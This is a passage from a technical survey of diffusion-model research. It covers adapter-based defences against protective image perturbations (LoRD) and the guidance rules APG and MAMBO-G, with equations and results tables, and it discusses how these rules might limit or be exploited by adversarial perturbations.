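| MetaCloak | 0.497 | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.642 |

Adapting the encoder undid much of the protection, even for MetaCloak, which was designed to survive changes to the image. Adapting only the decoder, with the same number of trainable parameters, had almost no effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that these protections work mainly through the encoder.

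The comparison has no score for unprotected photographs, so it doesn't show how much protection remains. It also covers only five people in each of two datasets. But the method needs only a small adapter. Against AdvDM on the second dataset, the smallest adapter raised the score from 0.350 to 0.525, and one with 32 times the rank raised it only to 0.544.

### Detecting attacked pictures during fine-tuning

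Zhu and Huang (2026), in *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models*, treat protective perturbations as a threat to people who fine-tune models for legitimate purposes. Their method, LoRD, changes the denoiser and leaves the encoder alone. It gives each adapter a second branch for attacked pictures and a small network that decides how much to use it. Leaving out a constant factor, a layer with input $u$ and frozen weights $W$ computes

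$$h=Wu+BAu+\lambda\,B'Au$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ form an ordinary adapter, and $B'$ belongs to the second branch. The small network outputs $\lambda$, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely it is that the picture has been attacked.

LoRD trains on 1,000 clean pictures and perturbed copies. Its loss combines the ordinary denoising error on both sets with a penalty for failing to tell them apart. A user can then train another adapter on top of LoRD for a particular subject. Zhu and Huang tested this against ACE, the targeted attack by Zheng and colleagues, at perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

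| Defence | FID, CelebA-HQ | FID, VGGFace2 | FID, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 154.2 | 182.8 | 133.3 |
| One-branch adversarial training | 146.7 | 152.5 | 150.1 |
| LoRD | 100.7 | 137.9 | 95.3 |

LoRD did best on all three sets, while one-branch training made the landscapes worse. Each FID is based on only 100 generated images, so the exact gaps are uncertain. LoRD's scores also stayed steady when Zhu and Huang changed the share of attacked images in the fine-tuning data.

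The detector was trained on a weak attack with two gradient steps and still helped against ACE, so it generalises to some extent. But ACE was not designed to evade LoRD, and an owner who knew about the detector could look for a perturbation that spoils fine-tuning while keeping $\lambda$ near zero. Neither CAT nor LoRD changes the guidance formula, and the experiments compare adapters, not guidance scales.

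### Why a high guidance scale oversaturates images

Even without an attack, a high $w$ often produces glaring colours and harsh contrast. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced much of this to one component of the guidance vector. They worked with implied clean images instead of noise predictions. If $D_c$ is the clean image predicted with the prompt and $D_u$ the one predicted without it, guidance gives

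$$\tilde D=D_c+(w-1)\,G,\qquad G=D_c-D_u$$

Adding the part of $G$ that is parallel to $D_c$ only makes the whole image more intense. If that part points the same way as $D_c$ and is 5% as long, guidance multiplies the image by about 1.3 at $w=7.5$ and by 1.7 at $w=15$. The perpendicular part, $G_\perp$, changes the content and accounts for most of the improvement in quality.

Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), makes three changes. It reduces the parallel part $G_\parallel$ by a factor $\kappa$, often close to zero:

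$$\tilde D=D_c+(w-1)\,(G_\perp+\kappa\,G_\parallel)$$

It also caps the length of $G$ at $R$ by multiplying $G$ by $\min(1,\,R/\lVert G\rVert)$. Finally, it subtracts a fraction of the guidance accumulated from earlier steps, a technique called reverse momentum. None of this needs another run of the network. On Stable Diffusion XL, guidance took about 0.45 milliseconds per step, compared with 130 milliseconds for the denoiser.

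| Model | $w$ | FID, ordinary guidance → APG | Saturation, ordinary guidance → APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.4 → 6.5 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.1 → 9.3 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.5 → 22.2 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.3 → 25.4 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

APG also covered more of the variety in real images. On EDM2-S, the length limit improved FID the most, and removing it raised FID from 6.5 to 7.9. Removing the projection had little effect on FID but raised saturation from 0.33 to 0.37. The projection has to use the predicted clean image, because projecting onto the predicted noise gave almost the same pictures as ordinary guidance.

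### Lowering the scale when the guidance vector is large

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MAMBO-G*, focus on the first sampling steps. Pure noise contains no information about the finished picture, so an ideal model's guidance vector at the first step depends only on the prompt. They confirmed this on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where different starting noises gave nearly identical guidance directions. A high guidance scale therefore pushes all samples for a prompt in nearly the same direction before any structure has formed.

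*MAMBO-G* compares the length of the guidance vector with that of the unconditional prediction, using velocities $v$ in place of noise predictions:

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert v_c-v_u\rVert}{\lVert v_u\rVert},\qquad w(r_t)=1+(w_{\max}-1)\,e^{-a r_t}$$

The default settings are $w_{\max}=10$ and $a=8$. The guidance scale is then 5.0 at $r_t=0.1$ and 1.4 at $r_t=0.4$. The ratio $r_t$ normally starts high and falls within a few steps, so guidance starts weak and then strengthens.

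The *MAMBO-G* rule is most useful when the sampler takes few steps. In ten-step tests on Qwen-Image, it raised the score from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, from 0.12 to 1.08. Using each step's average scale for every image gave 0.83, so adapting to each sample accounts for part of the gain. In a similar test, APG scored 0.85. Combining it with *MAMBO-G* gave 0.96, lower than *MAMBO-G* alone, though Zhu and colleagues present this result as evidence that the methods complement each other.

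The starting noise also mattered. For each prompt, they generated images from 20 random seeds at $w=7$ and split them by the ratio at the first step. The half with lower ratios had better ImageReward scores. A sampler could draw several starting noises and keep the one with the lowest ratio, which takes two network runs per candidate. This might avoid some naturally bad starting points, but it wouldn't help if an attacker chose the noise.

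### Which perturbations the guidance rules could limit

Neither guidance paper reports a test with adversarial perturbations, so any benefit against attacks is a conjecture. The formulas do rule out some possibilities.

Both rules limit the effect of a perturbation that makes the guidance vector unusually long. APG limits the length of the guidance term in $\tilde D$ to at most $(w-1)R$. The extra push in *MAMBO-G*, $(w-1)\lVert v_c-v_u\rVert$, is also limited because it equals $9r_te^{-8r_t}\lVert v_u\rVert$ at the default settings. The table compares this push with the push at a constant scale, both as multiples of $\lVert v_u\rVert$.

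| $r_t$ | $w$ chosen by *MAMBO-G* | Extra push, *MAMBO-G* | Extra push, constant $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.125 | 4.3 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 1.60 |

Either rule could reduce the effect of a harmful change to the prompt embedding if the change lengthens the guidance vector. But if an added token makes the model draw a car instead of a cat, the guidance vector may have a normal length and point towards the car, and neither rule would detect a problem. Both rules also leave the plain conditional prediction unchanged, so any damage to it remains.

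If an attack on the encoder shifts both predictions almost equally, their difference barely changes, so APG's length limit does not correct the shift. *MAMBO-G* might still set a different scale, because the shift can change $\lVert v_u\rVert$, but its rule does not ensure that the new scale helps.

APG and *MAMBO-G* respond differently to perturbations that shorten the guidance vector, as VOID's second loss does. APG never lengthens a short vector, while *MAMBO-G* raises the scale in response. If an attack halves $r_t$ from 0.1 to 0.05 without changing the vector's direction, the extra push under *MAMBO-G* therefore falls by about 25% instead of 50%. An attacker who wants the model to follow the prompt less closely could exploit the same mechanism with a perturbation that raises $r_t$ to 0.4, which nearly switches off the extra guidance.

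APG's projection could reduce an attack that works by exaggerating contrast. Most other patterns would pass through, because in a space with thousands of dimensions an unrelated pattern is almost perpendicular to the image. The projection can also add a small error, because a perturbation that changes $D_c$ also changes the direction that APG removes. To first order, this error is at most $(w-1)\lVert G\rVert/\lVert D_c\rVert$ times the change in $D_c$.

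A white-box attacker can include either rule when computing gradients, so a fair test would have to include it too, unlike the BPDA tests of GDMP.
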